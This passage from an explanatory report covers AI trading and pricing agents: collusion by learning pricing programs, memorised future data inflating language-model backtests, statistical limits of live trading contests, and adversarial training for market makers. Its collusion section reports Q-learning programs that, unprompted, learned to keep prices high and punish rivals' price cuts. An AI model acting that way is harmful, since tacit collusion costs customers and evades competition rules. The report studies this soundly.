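All these methods look for stable strategies. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, developed the first method that provably finds the optimal strategy instead, in a reasonable number of steps. It compares slightly different strategies after the environment has responded to each, then moves in the direction that did better. The proof again requires adding a strong enough term to the objective, here one that rewards random behaviour, so the result is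 optimal for the altered objective.

In the trading example, two such comparisons would be enough to find c. After others adapt, a quantity of 5 gives a profit per unit of 0 and a quantity of 2.5 gives a profit per unit of 5, so c is 1. But the trader has to keep to each quantity until others have adapted. This takes seconds in a simulator, though the answer depends on the value of c that its designer chose. The tax planner that trained alongside its workers had the same limitation.

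### Why self-play works in Go

Some programs perform well against opponents they have never met. AlphaGo trained for several weeks by playing against itself before it faced professional Go players. Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Such games have a minimax strategy, which gives the best result a player can guarantee against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the minimax strategy is to choose at random, giving each move a one-third chance. The player then breaks even on average, whatever the opponent does or learns.

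A program that finds the minimax strategy doesn't need to predict how others will respond. Self-play can find this strategy or come close, but the simplest version, in which a program always trains to beat its latest version, may go from rock to paper to scissors and back, much as the trader alternated between 5 and 0. The minimax strategy is also safe at the expense of missing some wins. Against someone who always plays rock, playing at random only draws on average, while paper would win every time.

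This guarantee is of little use in a market. A market has many traders, and one trader's gain need not be a loss for any particular other trader. In the trading example, if c is positive and q' could be anything, a trader can only be sure of not losing money by trading a quantity of zero.

When players have partly shared interests, there may be many equilibria, situations in which nobody gains by changing their own behaviour alone. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right. A simulated town can settle on either. If it settles on the side that real drivers don't use, a car trained there would be dangerous on real roads, even if its training had no flaws.

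The outcome may also depend on how the simulated people learn. Chen, Cont and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Monetary Model*, studied a simple economy that can settle at inflation of about 4 per cent or about 0.6 per cent a year. They paired each inflation rate with two kinds of tax rule, which gave four cases. Under adaptive learning, in which people update their forecasts from past errors, the economy settles in only two of the four. A household trained by deep reinforcement learning reached all four, though it was less precise about inflation in the low-inflation cases. Economists often use adaptive learning to decide which equilibria are plausible, so the choice of learning method would have changed which of these four they considered plausible.

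### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Researchers have tested these ideas most thoroughly on programs that set prices for sellers. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms that sell similar products and choose among 15 prices in each period. Each firm used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table estimating the long-run profit from each possible price, given both firms' last prices. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random, less often as training goes on.

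The researchers measured the profit gain, which is 0 per cent if the firms earn what they would under normal competition and 100 per cent if they earn as much as a monopoly. The average gain was 70 to 90 per cent across a wide range of learning settings. In their main example it was 85 per cent, falling to 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four. The programs could not communicate and were not told to cooperate.

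High prices alone could mean that the programs had failed to learn. To check, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its own price in response, and both prices then returned to their old level, usually within five to seven periods. This response made the first cut unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. When the programs had no memory of past prices, and so could not punish a price cut, the profit gain was small.

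In one typical setting, the programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years if prices change every five minutes. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) objects that simulations let programs experiment as much as they need, whereas a real firm would suffer substantial losses while its program tried random prices. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before learning is complete. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) also reports that newer programs based on neural networks learned to collude faster than Q-learning programs did, though only in some runs.

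The review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports little evidence that real firms make much use of Q-learning to set prices. It also cites work in which Q-learning programs did not collude at all if they kept experimenting often enough.

Prices can also end up high because programs ignore their rivals. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, simulated two sellers who each estimate demand from their own prices and sales, as if they had no competitor. In the example they plot, the competitive price is 1.56 and the price that maximizes joint profit is 2.08. With identical settings, one run ended near the lower price, another near the higher one and a third in between. But if the sellers keep experimenting at a steady rate, prices converge to the competitive level.

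Wu and Zeevi also found that a seller who takes the rival's price into account earns more than one who doesn't. This gives both sellers a reason to do so, and when both do, prices fall to the competitive level, so accidental collusion of this kind is unlikely to last. This result is weaker evidence against what Calvano and colleagues found, because Wu and Zeevi's sellers maximise only their immediate revenue and so have no reason to punish a price cut.

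Financial markets could give learning programs far more practice, since millions of trades can take place in hours or days. But Calvano and colleagues caution that their model doesn't apply directly to such markets, partly because traders usually have less power over prices than shops do. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji have since built a model of a financial market where informed traders use reinforcement learning. Their simulated traders also earned more than they would have under competition. In some conditions they did so by punishing aggressive trading, and in others because they had all learned to trade too cautiously.

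### Meeting a new rival

The programs in these simulations trained with the same rivals they were tested against. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new rivals, the average profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent. That is close to the competitive level, since rounding prices to the 15 available values can by itself produce a gain of 12 per cent. The programs had learned to cooperate with one specific rival. They adapted to the new one in less than a tenth of the original training time, but ended with a somewhat lower gain than before.

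In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) trained pairs of Q-learning programs separately, then swapped the partners or changed the market. Collusion consistently broke down, and prices returned to roughly the competitive level. Further learning could restore collusion, but it took so many rounds that they think it is unlikely to be practical in a real market. They describe the breakdown as overfitting to the rival. It resembles backtest overfitting, except that the programs fitted one opponent's behaviour instead of chance patterns in one price history.

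Simpler strategies sometimes transferred better. In some settings, programs that could see only their own last price, not their rival's, still colluded when paired with a new partner. Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that regulators should worry less about programs that learn to collude on their own and more about firms that coordinate the design of their programs.

This skill transfers poorly, which is good for customers, but the same weakness affects useful cooperation. A program trained to share a road or a resource with copies of itself may have learned conventions that others don't follow.

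### The German petrol stations

Evidence from real markets is scarce. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Most of these changes occurred around the time it became available. Because stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, the researchers used adoption decisions at each brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations.

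Profit margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if all the stations adopted. In an early working paper, Assad and colleagues estimated that margins rose by an average of 9 per cent at stations with competitors and 28 per cent in two-station markets where both adopted. The published abstract gives no percentages.

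The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, since stations without competitors should also have benefited if it had only helped stations estimate demand or cut costs. The researchers could not observe the programs, so they could not determine how this happened. The programs may have learned to punish price cuts or made the same mistakes as Wu and Zeevi's sellers. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, also discuss the possibility that a software supplier acts as a hub that coordinates its customers.

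The results are compatible with the finding that programs that are new to each other fail to collude in simulation. Neighbouring stations face the same rivals every day, so their programs could adapt to each other after installation. Programs from the same supplier might also have been similar from the start.

### What a simulator would need for a newcomer

To stay valid for a new trader, a simulator has to model how others would learn about that trader. In the trading example, this means knowing c. We can't estimate c from records that predate the trader, because q' was zero throughout, so a simulator with any value of c would fit them perfectly. This is Lucas's problem of estimating θ(λ) for a rule that nobody has tried.

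The simulator also needs to model what competitors can see and how long they remember it. A simulated market that resets every day would never reach the second stage of the example, where the profit of 25 has disappeared.

If the market has several equilibria, the simulator also has to start from the one that real traders are in, or at least include the others. One way to do this is to train many separate groups of simulated traders, with different learning methods and random starts, and keep some groups out of the newcomer's training. Those groups can then be used to test the newcomer out of sample, as in Eschenbaum and colleagues' experiments. Such a test can expose a strategy that works only with the traders it trained with, but it can't show whether any of the groups resembles the real market.

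A trader who doesn't know c can still use the simulator to compare how much different wrong guesses would lose. Suppose c could be anywhere from 1 to 3. Trading 2.5, the best quantity if c is 1, earns nothing if c is 3. Trading 1.25, the best quantity if c is 3, still earns 9.4 if c is 1, which is three quarters of the maximum. (Training against adversaries, which a later section covers, applies the same reasoning to more complicated strategies.) But the trader needs other evidence to set the range, such as the experience of similar traders or a live trial long enough for others to respond.

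Finally, the simulator has to include its other users. Suppose it correctly sets c to 1, and five traders use it to choose their strategies. It recommends that each buy 2.5 and predicts earnings of 12.5. If the rest of the market adapts to their combined purchases of 12.5, each trader instead loses 12.5, since 2.5 × (10 − 12.5 − 2.5) = −12.5.

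## Can language-model traders earn returns when the future is hidden from them?

A language model tested on real historical prices may have been trained on news and commentary published after the simulated trading date. In a backtest of 2023, it might buy a share because its training text reported that the share rose that year. A simulated market avoids this problem because what will happen there isn't known in advance.

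Ordinary programs can suffer from look-ahead bias too, usually through a mistake in the data or the code. Swedroe's *Machine Learning Can't Pick Winning Funds* describes a 2023 study in which machine learning seemed to find mutual funds that earned an extra 2.4 per cent a year after costs. Researchers who repeated the study traced the result to a coding error that let the program use future data. Correcting the code can remove that kind of error, but it doesn't remove what a language model learned in training.

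### What the models remember

A model's training cutoff is the date at which its training text ends. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) cites experiments in which OpenAI's GPT-4o recalled closing levels of the S&P 500 index to within 1 per cent for dates before its cutoff, but made far larger errors for later dates.

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested whether models remember how individual shares moved. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, how companies' shares had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, giving it only the company name and the dates. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves. It got the direction right 75 per cent of the time, against 53 per cent for always guessing the more common direction. For windows after the model's cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero. On the 2022 windows,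 the correlation was 0.52 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.06 for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta.

### Ways to keep the future out

The simplest remedy is to test a model only on dates after its cutoff. This leaves little data, and testing has to start again for each new model with a later cutoff. A fair comparison between two models can use only the dates after both cutoffs. A drop in performance after the cutoff is also hard to interpret, because the market may have changed at the same time.

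Researchers who want a longer test can run a "blind" one, which replaces each company's name with a code and each date with a day number. They need to change the data because telling a model to ignore its memory doesn't work reliably, according to an experiment cited in *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Even in a blind test, models can sometimes recognise a company from other clues. Hiding names also removes knowledge that a trader could legitimately use, such as the fact that a company is a bank, so a blind test may underestimate what a model can do.

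A third remedy is to use a model trained only on text from before the test period, which cannot have memorized what happened during it. But few such models exist, and a trader who goes live would probably prefer a newer model, which the backtest would not have tested.

Live trading avoids the problem because the future hasn't happened yet. But each trading day happens only once, so nobody can repeat a live test or run next year's model on the same days.

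### When the remembered period ends

Benhenda compared the second half of 2024 with six months of 2021 that ordinary models had probably read about. In both periods, buying and holding five large technology shares returned about 25 per cent. The agents chose how to divide their money among the same five shares each month, with their real names visible. The table shows how far each agent finished ahead of buying and holding, in percentage points:

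| Model or rule | 2021 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Pitinf-Small | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Pitinf-Medium | +2.4 | +3.3 | +0.9 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Momentum rule | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Mean-reversion rule | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |

The Pitinf models are commercial products with a cutoff of January 2020, so their training text should not include either period. Their results barely changed, while the three ordinary models lost most or all of their lead.

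A strategy can fall short of its backtest and still beat the market. Llama 3.1 70B did much worse in 2024 than in 2021, but it still finished 4 points ahead of buying and holding. That lead would have disappointed an investor who had expected 19 points.

Memory may not explain all of the models' decline. The mean-reversion rule, which buys the shares that have recently done worst, has no memory of the future and still lost 10.8 points between the two periods. The test covered only five shares and two half-years, so differences between the markets in those periods could explain part of the models' decline. The Pitinf models' steady results suggest that memory played a part, but Pitinf-Small was steady because it earned almost exactly what buying and holding did. Pitinf-Large, the best of them, did about as well as a simple momentum rule.

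### News that arrives too early

A backtest can also reveal the future through the news it gives the model. Wang showed this with a fixed rule that uses no language model. The rule buys a share for a day after a headline reports that the company beat forecasts or raised its outlook, and sells it short if the company missed forecasts or cut its outlook.

Many backtests match headlines to prices by calendar date. If a company reports good results at 16:05, five minutes after the market closes, the backtest pairs the headline with that day's closing price and buys at that price. In Wang's test on data from 2026, a trading rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade this way. When Wang released each headline at its publication time and traded at the next opening price, the same rule lost 6.7 basis points per trade. The difference came from 178 headlines published after the close, which seemed to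 earn 103 basis points each when matched by date.

The false profit appears only when agents see a headline early and can still trade at a price set before the news. In another test, Wang showed language-model agents the evening's headlines before they decided, but made them trade at the next day's opening price. Their returns did not improve, because that price already reflected the news.

To catch such leaks, Wang's backtest, rta-bench-1, replaces all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones and rebuilds the earlier prompts. If a prompt changes, it must have contained future data. Wang planted 48 leaks to test the check. It missed 12 at first, because the agents decided only every fifth trading day and the chosen days fell between decisions. It caught all 48 when Wang chose decision days. The check can't detect what a model learned in training, since that never appears in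 the prompt.

### Ninety-one runs on US shares

Wang's agents traded 56 large US stocks in three periods: a rising market in 2026, a falling one in 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. After the close of every fifth trading day, the model received prices, technical indicators, its current holdings and up to three recent headlines per stock, and returned orders. It could hold up to ten stocks, but could not borrow or sell short. Orders went through at the next opening price, with trading costs and a square-root charge for market impact.

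Wang ran six models from four companies, with names shown in some runs and hidden in others. These are the average returns with names hidden, in per cent:

| Model or strategy | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8 | −3.7 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3 | −8.4 | +13.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2 | −5.3 | +16.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1 | +0.4 | +25.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4 | +1.4 | +7.4 |
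| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6 | −1.6 | +10.6 |
| S&P 500 fund | +12.1 | −18.6 | +17.2 |
| Equal amounts of all 56 shares | +11.4 | −12.4 | +40.1 |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0 | −5.9 | +67.4 |

The 2020 returns are inflated for any strategy that held these shares, because Wang picked the 56 from today's largest companies. A trader in 2020 could not have known which companies those would be.

All six models beat the S&P 500 fund in 2022, but mainly because they kept much of their money in cash. To separate this from skill at choosing shares, Wang fitted the regression

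r(t) = α + β₁ × market(t) + β₂ × size(t) + β₃ × growth(t) + β₄ × momentum(t) + error(t),

where r(t) is the agent's return on day t above the interest on cash. The four factors are the returns from holding the market, and from favouring small companies, growth companies and recent winners. Each β measures the agent's exposure to one factor. Alpha (α) is the part of the return that the exposures don't explain.

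GPT-5.6 Luna finished 15 points ahead of the fund in 2022. But its average market exposure was only 0.29, so it would be expected to lose about 5 per cent when the market lost 18.6 per cent. After adjusting for its other exposures as well, its average alpha was −3.0 per cent a year.

None of the 91 runs produced a statistically significant alpha. When Wang split each return into its parts and added up their absolute sizes, market and style exposure made up 78 per cent of the total in the median run.

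A single run is a weak test, however. Its alpha has a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points a year, so a measured alpha would have to be around 14 per cent to be statistically significant. The average alpha over all the runs is more informative: it was −2.3 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.7 to 0.1, which all but rules out a useful advantage for the models on average. One model might still have had a small advantage that the others' losses concealed.

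The results for individual trades were similar. Wang compared each of 9,101 purchases and sales with the same trade in randomly chosen shares from the same sector. The models' runs ranked at the 54th percentile, compared with the 50th expected on average if the models had no skill. The shares they sold beat the S&P 500 fund by 0.32 per cent over the next five days.

The agents also timed the 2020 crash badly. They had 69 per cent of their money in shares at the peak in February, 14 per cent at the low in March, and only 42 per cent at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

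### Luck between identical runs

Returns from two runs of the same model in the same period that differed only in their random seed were 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In the blind runs, the seed determines the companies' code names. Repeating runs with the same seed on a slightly different version of the software changed the return by 5.4 points, so the code names probably weren't the main cause of the difference. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and one different purchase affects every later decision.

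In 2026, the average returns of the best and worst models were only 8.7 points apart, so a ranking based on one run of each would depend heavily on luck. Wang ran the three Claude models only once per period with names hidden, so Sonnet's lead in the table is weak evidence that it trades better.

### Remembering without profiting

Memory did not visibly help in these tests, although GPT-5.6 Luna could recall 2022 well when asked directly. Wang compared 43 pairs of runs that differed in whether the agent saw real names. Returns averaged 1.3 points higher with real names, but the agents also held more of the market in 38 of the 43 pairs. In a separate test, real names did not improve GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts either.

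This seems to conflict with Benhenda's results, in which ordinary models did far better in the remembered period, but the models and tasks differed. Benhenda's agents chose among only five famous companies, whose price histories are probably easier to recall. Part of the gap in Benhenda's results may also reflect differences between the two markets, as the drop in the mean-reversion rule's performance suggests. Finding that a model remembers a period doesn't show how much that memory inflates its backtest, so the effect has to be measured for each task.

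### Was the news any use?

All five models that traded regularly preferred shares with positive news. But the news score Wang's software gave them had a rank correlation of only 0.004 with returns over the next five days relative to the S&P 500 fund.

Wang then ran two of the models without headlines, and again with each company's headlines swapped for another's. Removing the headlines changed returns by −0.3 points on average (confidence interval −3.4 to +2.7), and swapping them changed returns by −2.2 points (−5.3 to +1.1). Wang concludes that the agents earned as much without their headlines. But the intervals are wide enough that the right headlines could still have added a few points per period, which would matter to an investor.

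Prices may have reacted before the agents could trade. After earnings news or company forecasts released outside trading hours, shares moved 0.83 per cent in the direction of the news within about the first hour. A trader who bought or sold after that and held until the next day's close would have earned 0.55 per cent after costs, though this result was just short of statistical significance. An agent that reacts within an hour or so might therefore still profit, but the agents in the main test often had to wait much longer.

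These results come from small and mid-sized models that answered one prompt per decision, without tools or long-term memory. The results don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 could trade, especially if they had their own data or could develop and test new signals. If a model tested many signals, its results would also need the correction for multiple trials described earlier.

### Models that beat the Chinese market

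Zhu and colleagues, from Tsinghua University and the AI company Stepfun, tested ten models they describe as frontier models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models traded the 300 shares in a major Chinese index from January 2024 to April 2026. They could use six tools to look up prices and compare shares, but they received no news or company accounts, and the researchers hid all names and dates.

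Five of the ten beat the index, which rose 36.9 per cent. The table divides their returns into the part from the market, the part from styles such as momentum, and the part from choosing particular shares. All figures are percentages for the whole period:

| Model | Total return | Market | Style | Choice of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.3 | 41.8 | 29.2 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3 | 40.0 | 11.8 | −14.9 |
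| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 61.0 | 42.5 | 15.5 | −4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8 | 35.0 | 16.6 | +0.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.3 | 29.6 | 26.4 | −7.4 |

The parts don't add up to the total because the first column is a compounded return from the median run, while the others are sums of daily returns averaged over several runs. For GPT-5.5, the parts add up to only 36.9 per cent. Compounding can't explain a gap that large, so its runs probably differed widely. On average, it may have done no better than the index.

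The other five models lost between 13.7 and 77.8 points through their choice of shares. The four worst also traded the most, and trading costs may account for some of their losses.

All ten models gained from their investment style, including Qwen3.6-Plus, which gained 29 points, and one model that lost money overall. Choosing a profitable style can take skill, but gains across all ten suggest a shared habit that happened to suit the period. They favoured volatile shares that had recently risen. The researchers also tested 18 conventional machine-learning programs, which favoured calmer shares, and the best of those returned 86.6 per cent. Only a test over several different markets could show whether the language models' preference was a good one. In Wang's US runs, avoiding growth companies saved money in 2022 but earned little in 2026.

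Zhu and colleagues also tested whether ten models could identify the companies from the disguised data. The best model included the right company among its five guesses 10.2 per cent of the time, compared with 1.7 per cent for five random guesses from 300 names. Some clues therefore remained, but no model got both the company and the approximate date right in more than 1.5 per cent of cases.

Hiding the names changed the reasons Stepfun's own model gave for its trades. When names were visible, the reasons included a description of one company as a "liquor leader" and another's price jump on a particular day, neither of which was in the model's data. When names were hidden, the reasons included only price patterns. The model's median return hardly changed, at −2.1 per cent with names and −1.8 per cent without. This agrees with Wang's finding that a model may draw on its memory without making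 money from it.

### JPMorgan's twenty simulated years

In July 2026, strategists at JPMorgan reported on eight AI agents that move money between investments as market conditions change. According to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026), all eight beat both the bank's rules-based model and a traditional portfolio of 60 per cent shares and 40 per cent bonds. EMARKETER's *JPMorgan’s AI agents outperformed traditional investment portfolios in a simulation* reports that the agents ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic and sorted market conditions into types such as stagflation.

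The best agent earned 0.7 percentage points a year more than the 60/40 portfolio over twenty simulated years, with lower volatility, according to 李 in *AI基金经理更厉害*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The lower volatility means the agent did not earn more simply by taking more risk.

The agents' results could still be due to luck. If an agent's return typically differed from the 60/40 portfolio's by 4 points in a single year, chance would move a twenty-year average by about 4/√20, or 0.9 points, which is more than the best agent's advantage. All eight agents did well, but this is weaker evidence against luck than it seems, because they traded through the same history and probably had much in common.

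The models' memory is a bigger concern, because nearly all of the twenty years came before their training cutoffs. A model that recognises the market of autumn 2008 may also remember that shares kept falling until the following March. Shaw (2026), in *JPMorgan's AI beat the 60-40 in tests; advisors aren't worried*, reports that the researchers could not rule out that the agents had in effect cheated. The strategists themselves warned against treating the results as proof that AI can consistently beat the market.

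### How much can a live contest show?

Several projects, including LiveTradeBench, AI-Trader and Agent Market Arena, now let language models trade on live prices. DeepFund runs a live fund for the same purpose. These tests remove look-ahead bias, but they can be very short. LiveTradeBench ran for 50 days.

Suppose a model is skilled enough to beat the market by an average of 5 percentage points a year, which would be excellent. Over 50 trading days, that skill should add about 1 point to its return. If its returns relative to the market have a volatility of 15 per cent a year, luck alone would typically move its result by 15 × √(50/252), or 6.7 points, in either direction. In a contest between ten equally skilled models whose luck is independent, the winner should finish about 10 points above the group's average. A contest this short can identify a model that loses money very quickly, but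 it provides little evidence about which of the others is best.

Live trading can in principle also show how competitors respond to a strategy, but competitors have little reason to respond to a small account that trades for 50 days. They would have more reason if many investors used similar models. The five models that traded regularly in Wang's tests came from three companies, and all five preferred shares with good news. If large funds followed such models, they might often place the same orders at the same time, and a backtest of one model would not show the effect.

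## How fast can an AI system learn from live markets and institutions?

A 50-day contest between trading models gives little evidence about their skill. How long a live test has to run depends on how large the model's advantage is and how many separate results each day provides.

### How long a track record takes

Researchers usually judge a track record by its t-statistic and look for a value of about 2. Benhamou, Saltiel and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Sharpe ratio*, show how it follows from the Sharpe ratio. With a yearly ratio SR and y years of independent returns,

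t ≈ SR × √y, so y ≈ (t / SR)².

| True Sharpe ratio | Time until the expected t-statistic is 2 | Time for an 80% chance of reaching 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 years | 32 years |
| 1 | 4 years | 8 years |
| 3 | 5 months | 11 months |
| 10 | 10 trading days | 20 trading days |

The times in the last column are longer because luck lowers a result as often as it raises it. After four years, a strategy with a true ratio of 1 has only an even chance of passing.

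High Sharpe ratios usually come from making many bets. If the average profit on a trade is 1 per cent of its standard deviation, a hundred independent trades a year give a ratio of 0.1, and a million give 10. A firm that trades every few seconds can therefore find out within weeks whether a strategy works, while one that trades monthly may need decades.

These times also assume that one month's return is no guide to the next. If the correlation between successive months is 0.3, the usual method of turning monthly figures into a yearly Sharpe ratio overstates it by about a third. A strategy that seems to have a ratio of 1 really has one of about 0.75, and needs seven years instead of four. (Benhamou and colleagues state that the usual method understates the ratio in this case, but their own formula implies the opposite.)

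*OOM-RL II* (Liu and Chen, 2026) describes a year of live trading in Chinese shares by a system whose code was written mostly by language-model agents under human direction. The account gained 11.1 per cent while the index lost 6.1 per cent. Its Sharpe ratio was 0.67 and its estimated alpha was 14.5 per cent a year, but the p-value was 0.275, so luck could easily explain the result. If the same performance continued, the t-statistic would reach 2 after about three years and four months.

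Anyone who judged the system earlier could have concluded that it did better or worse than the index, depending on the months they looked at. From March to June it lost 14.8 per cent while the index rose, and from July to September it gained 15.2 per cent while the index fell. The developers changed the software several times during the year and have no complete record of which version made which recommendation. They can't tell whether the recovery came from a repair, a change in the market or luck.

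### Orders give quick feedback and reforms give almost none

Order execution means carrying out a purchase or sale that somebody has already decided on. The broker learns what an order cost within hours and has many other orders to compare it with.

*Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* (2026) compared a program trained by reinforcement learning with a schedule that follows the usual pattern of trading volume. On average, the program paid 2.13 basis points more than the price at the start of an order, while the schedule paid 5.23 more. The comparison used 4,900 orders worth $21 billion, but it took place in a simulator, so the saving may not carry over to a real market.

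A broker could find out quickly. Suppose the true saving is 3.1 basis points, and luck typically moves the cost of a single order by 50. If the broker assigns orders to the two methods at random, each method needs about

n = 2 × (2 × 50 / 3.1)² ≈ 2,100 orders

before the difference stands out by two standard errors. At 1,000 orders a day, that takes just over four days. It would take longer if many of the orders went out at the same time, because a single market movement would then affect all of them.

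Suppose a country's growth rate varies by 2 percentage points from year to year, and a tax reform raises it by 0.2 points. Even an economist who knew exactly what average growth would have been without the reform would need (2 × 2 / 0.2)², or 400, years of data to see the effect. Over that time the reform would more than double national income. Narrower measures, such as how many people changed their working hours, respond sooner but leave out the indirect effects.

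Mergers are no easier to learn from. A company that buys a competitor gets one result, several years later, and never sees how the two firms would have done apart. Managers can study other companies' mergers, but those companies chose to merge for reasons that also affect the outcome.

### Experiments with real orders

Trading firms can measure some of what a simulator gets wrong by sending small orders to the live market. *The good, the bad, and latency* describes an experiment with millions of orders on two cryptocurrency exchanges, Bybit and Binance. The researchers compared the result of each order with what the latest snapshot of the order book had implied. The two can differ because the book changes while the order is on its way.

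In another live experiment on Binance, Cucuringu, Howison and Shestopaloff (2025) tested orders that wait in the book until somebody accepts them. They found that the orders most likely to be filled earned the least afterwards, which makes some commonly cited strategies highly unprofitable. A waiting order to buy is filled when somebody sells, and heavy selling often precedes a further fall in price. A simulator that filled waiting orders at random would not reproduce this pattern.

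Simulators can also be too pessimistic. *Price Improvement and Payment for Order Flow* reports an experiment in which random stocks were bought at random times through randomly chosen brokers. Orders sent directly to the market got significantly better prices than the official best quotes, so a backtest that used those quotes would have overstated the cost.

Larger firms run randomised comparisons on their ordinary business. *Time series experiments and causal estimands* (2017) describes one at AHL Partners, a quantitative trading group. AHL's algorithms decide which futures to hold, and either a human trader or another algorithm carries out each order. In 2016 the firm chose between the two at random for 2,271 orders in ten markets. One method typically took 20 to 45 minutes per order and the other less than 15. If chance moves the cost of an order by 50 basis points, a sample of this size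 can detect a difference of about 4 basis points between the two methods.

The analysis doesn't need a model of how prices behave. A computer redraws the random assignments many times and counts how often the difference between the methods is at least as large as the one observed. The test still works if the firm changes the assignment odds along the way, as AHL did in three markets in July, as long as it records them.

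Other firms say they do the same. Quantitative Brokers' *Analyzing A/B Testing* (2022) describes experiments on the firm's clients' orders, and FlexTrade, a software vendor with a commercial interest in the practice, promotes "algo wheels" that randomly assign orders to brokers' algorithms in trials. But these comparisons show only which method is cheaper in the present market. If a firm moved all its orders to the cheaper method, competitors would have more reason to study it.

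Firms also re-estimate their models often, and each time they have to choose how much past data to use. Suppose a broker handles 1,000 orders a month, the cost of each order varies randomly by about 50 basis points, and the true average cost drifts by half a basis point a month. An estimate from only the latest month is noisy, while one from a whole year is out of date. The error is smallest with a little under three months of data. For a broker with ten times as many orders, it is smallest with about five weeks.

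Re-estimating every three months works for trading costs because the data arrive quickly, but three months of returns are not enough to tell whether a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 still has an advantage. Revising the strategy before enough data accumulate causes the trouble that Liu and Chen had, unless the firm sets the rules for revisions in advance. It can then evaluate the whole procedure, including its updates, over a longer period.

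### Training in a hostile market

If a firm doesn't know which simulated market is right, it can train a strategy in many of them. It can also add an adversary that chooses the market's settings to make the strategy lose.

The trading example from two sections ago shows the difference. The trader earns q × (10 − cq − q) once others have adapted to a quantity q, and c, the strength of their response, lies somewhere between 1 and 3:

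| Training | Quantity learned | Earnings if c is 1 | Earnings if c is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c is always 1 | 2.50 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| c varies evenly from 1 to 3 | 1.67 | 11.1 | 5.6 |
| An adversary chooses c | 1.25 | 9.4 | 6.3 |

The adversary always picks 3, so the strategy learns to be cautious and gives up some profit if the market is more favorable. The protection weakens outside the training range, and if c is really 8, even the most cautious of these strategies loses money.

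*Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Spooner and Savani, 2020) applied adversarial training to market makers, traders who offer to buy and sell at the same time and earn the difference between the two prices. A market maker loses money if it accumulates a large holding just before the price moves against it. Spooner and Savani turned a standard model of this problem into a zero-sum game, in which an adversary controls market conditions and gains whatever the market maker loses. The market maker learned to avoid risk without an explicit penalty for taking it, and it did better than conventionally trained ones even in tests with no adversary. However, the tests used the same family of simulated markets, so they show that the strategy tolerates wrong settings within the model but leave open whether it would work if the model itself were wrong.

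In *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow* (Lillo, 2026), a market maker trained on steady order flow beat a standard formula in those conditions but lost heavily when orders kept arriving on one side, as they do when someone executes a metaorder. Adding two signals, including one that detects changes in the direction of orders, made it profitable again. More training on the scenarios where it had earned least improved its results further.

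Training against simulated traders can also teach a strategy to avoid provoking reactions to its orders. In *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025), programs learned to sell shares in simulated markets with different kinds of traders. When the other traders acted at random, the programs placed orders aggressively. When some of them reacted to large visible orders, the programs learned to place a bigger sale without provoking them. Whether this would work with real traders depends on whether they watch for the same signs as the simulated ones.

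### Aiden

The best-documented commercial use of reinforcement learning in trade execution is Aiden, which the Canadian bank RBC launched in 2020. A client asks the bank to buy a number of shares by a certain time. According to RBC Borealis, the bank's AI research group, a neural network then chooses at each step how aggressively to trade, from buying immediately to withdrawing the orders already waiting. The network bases each choice on several hundred measurements of the market and of its own recent actions.

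The reward depends on the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), the average price of all trades in the share over the period. If the VWAP is $50.00 and Aiden pays $50.02, it has done 4 basis points worse. This comparison gives a quick score, and a fairly precise one because a rise in the whole market affects both prices.

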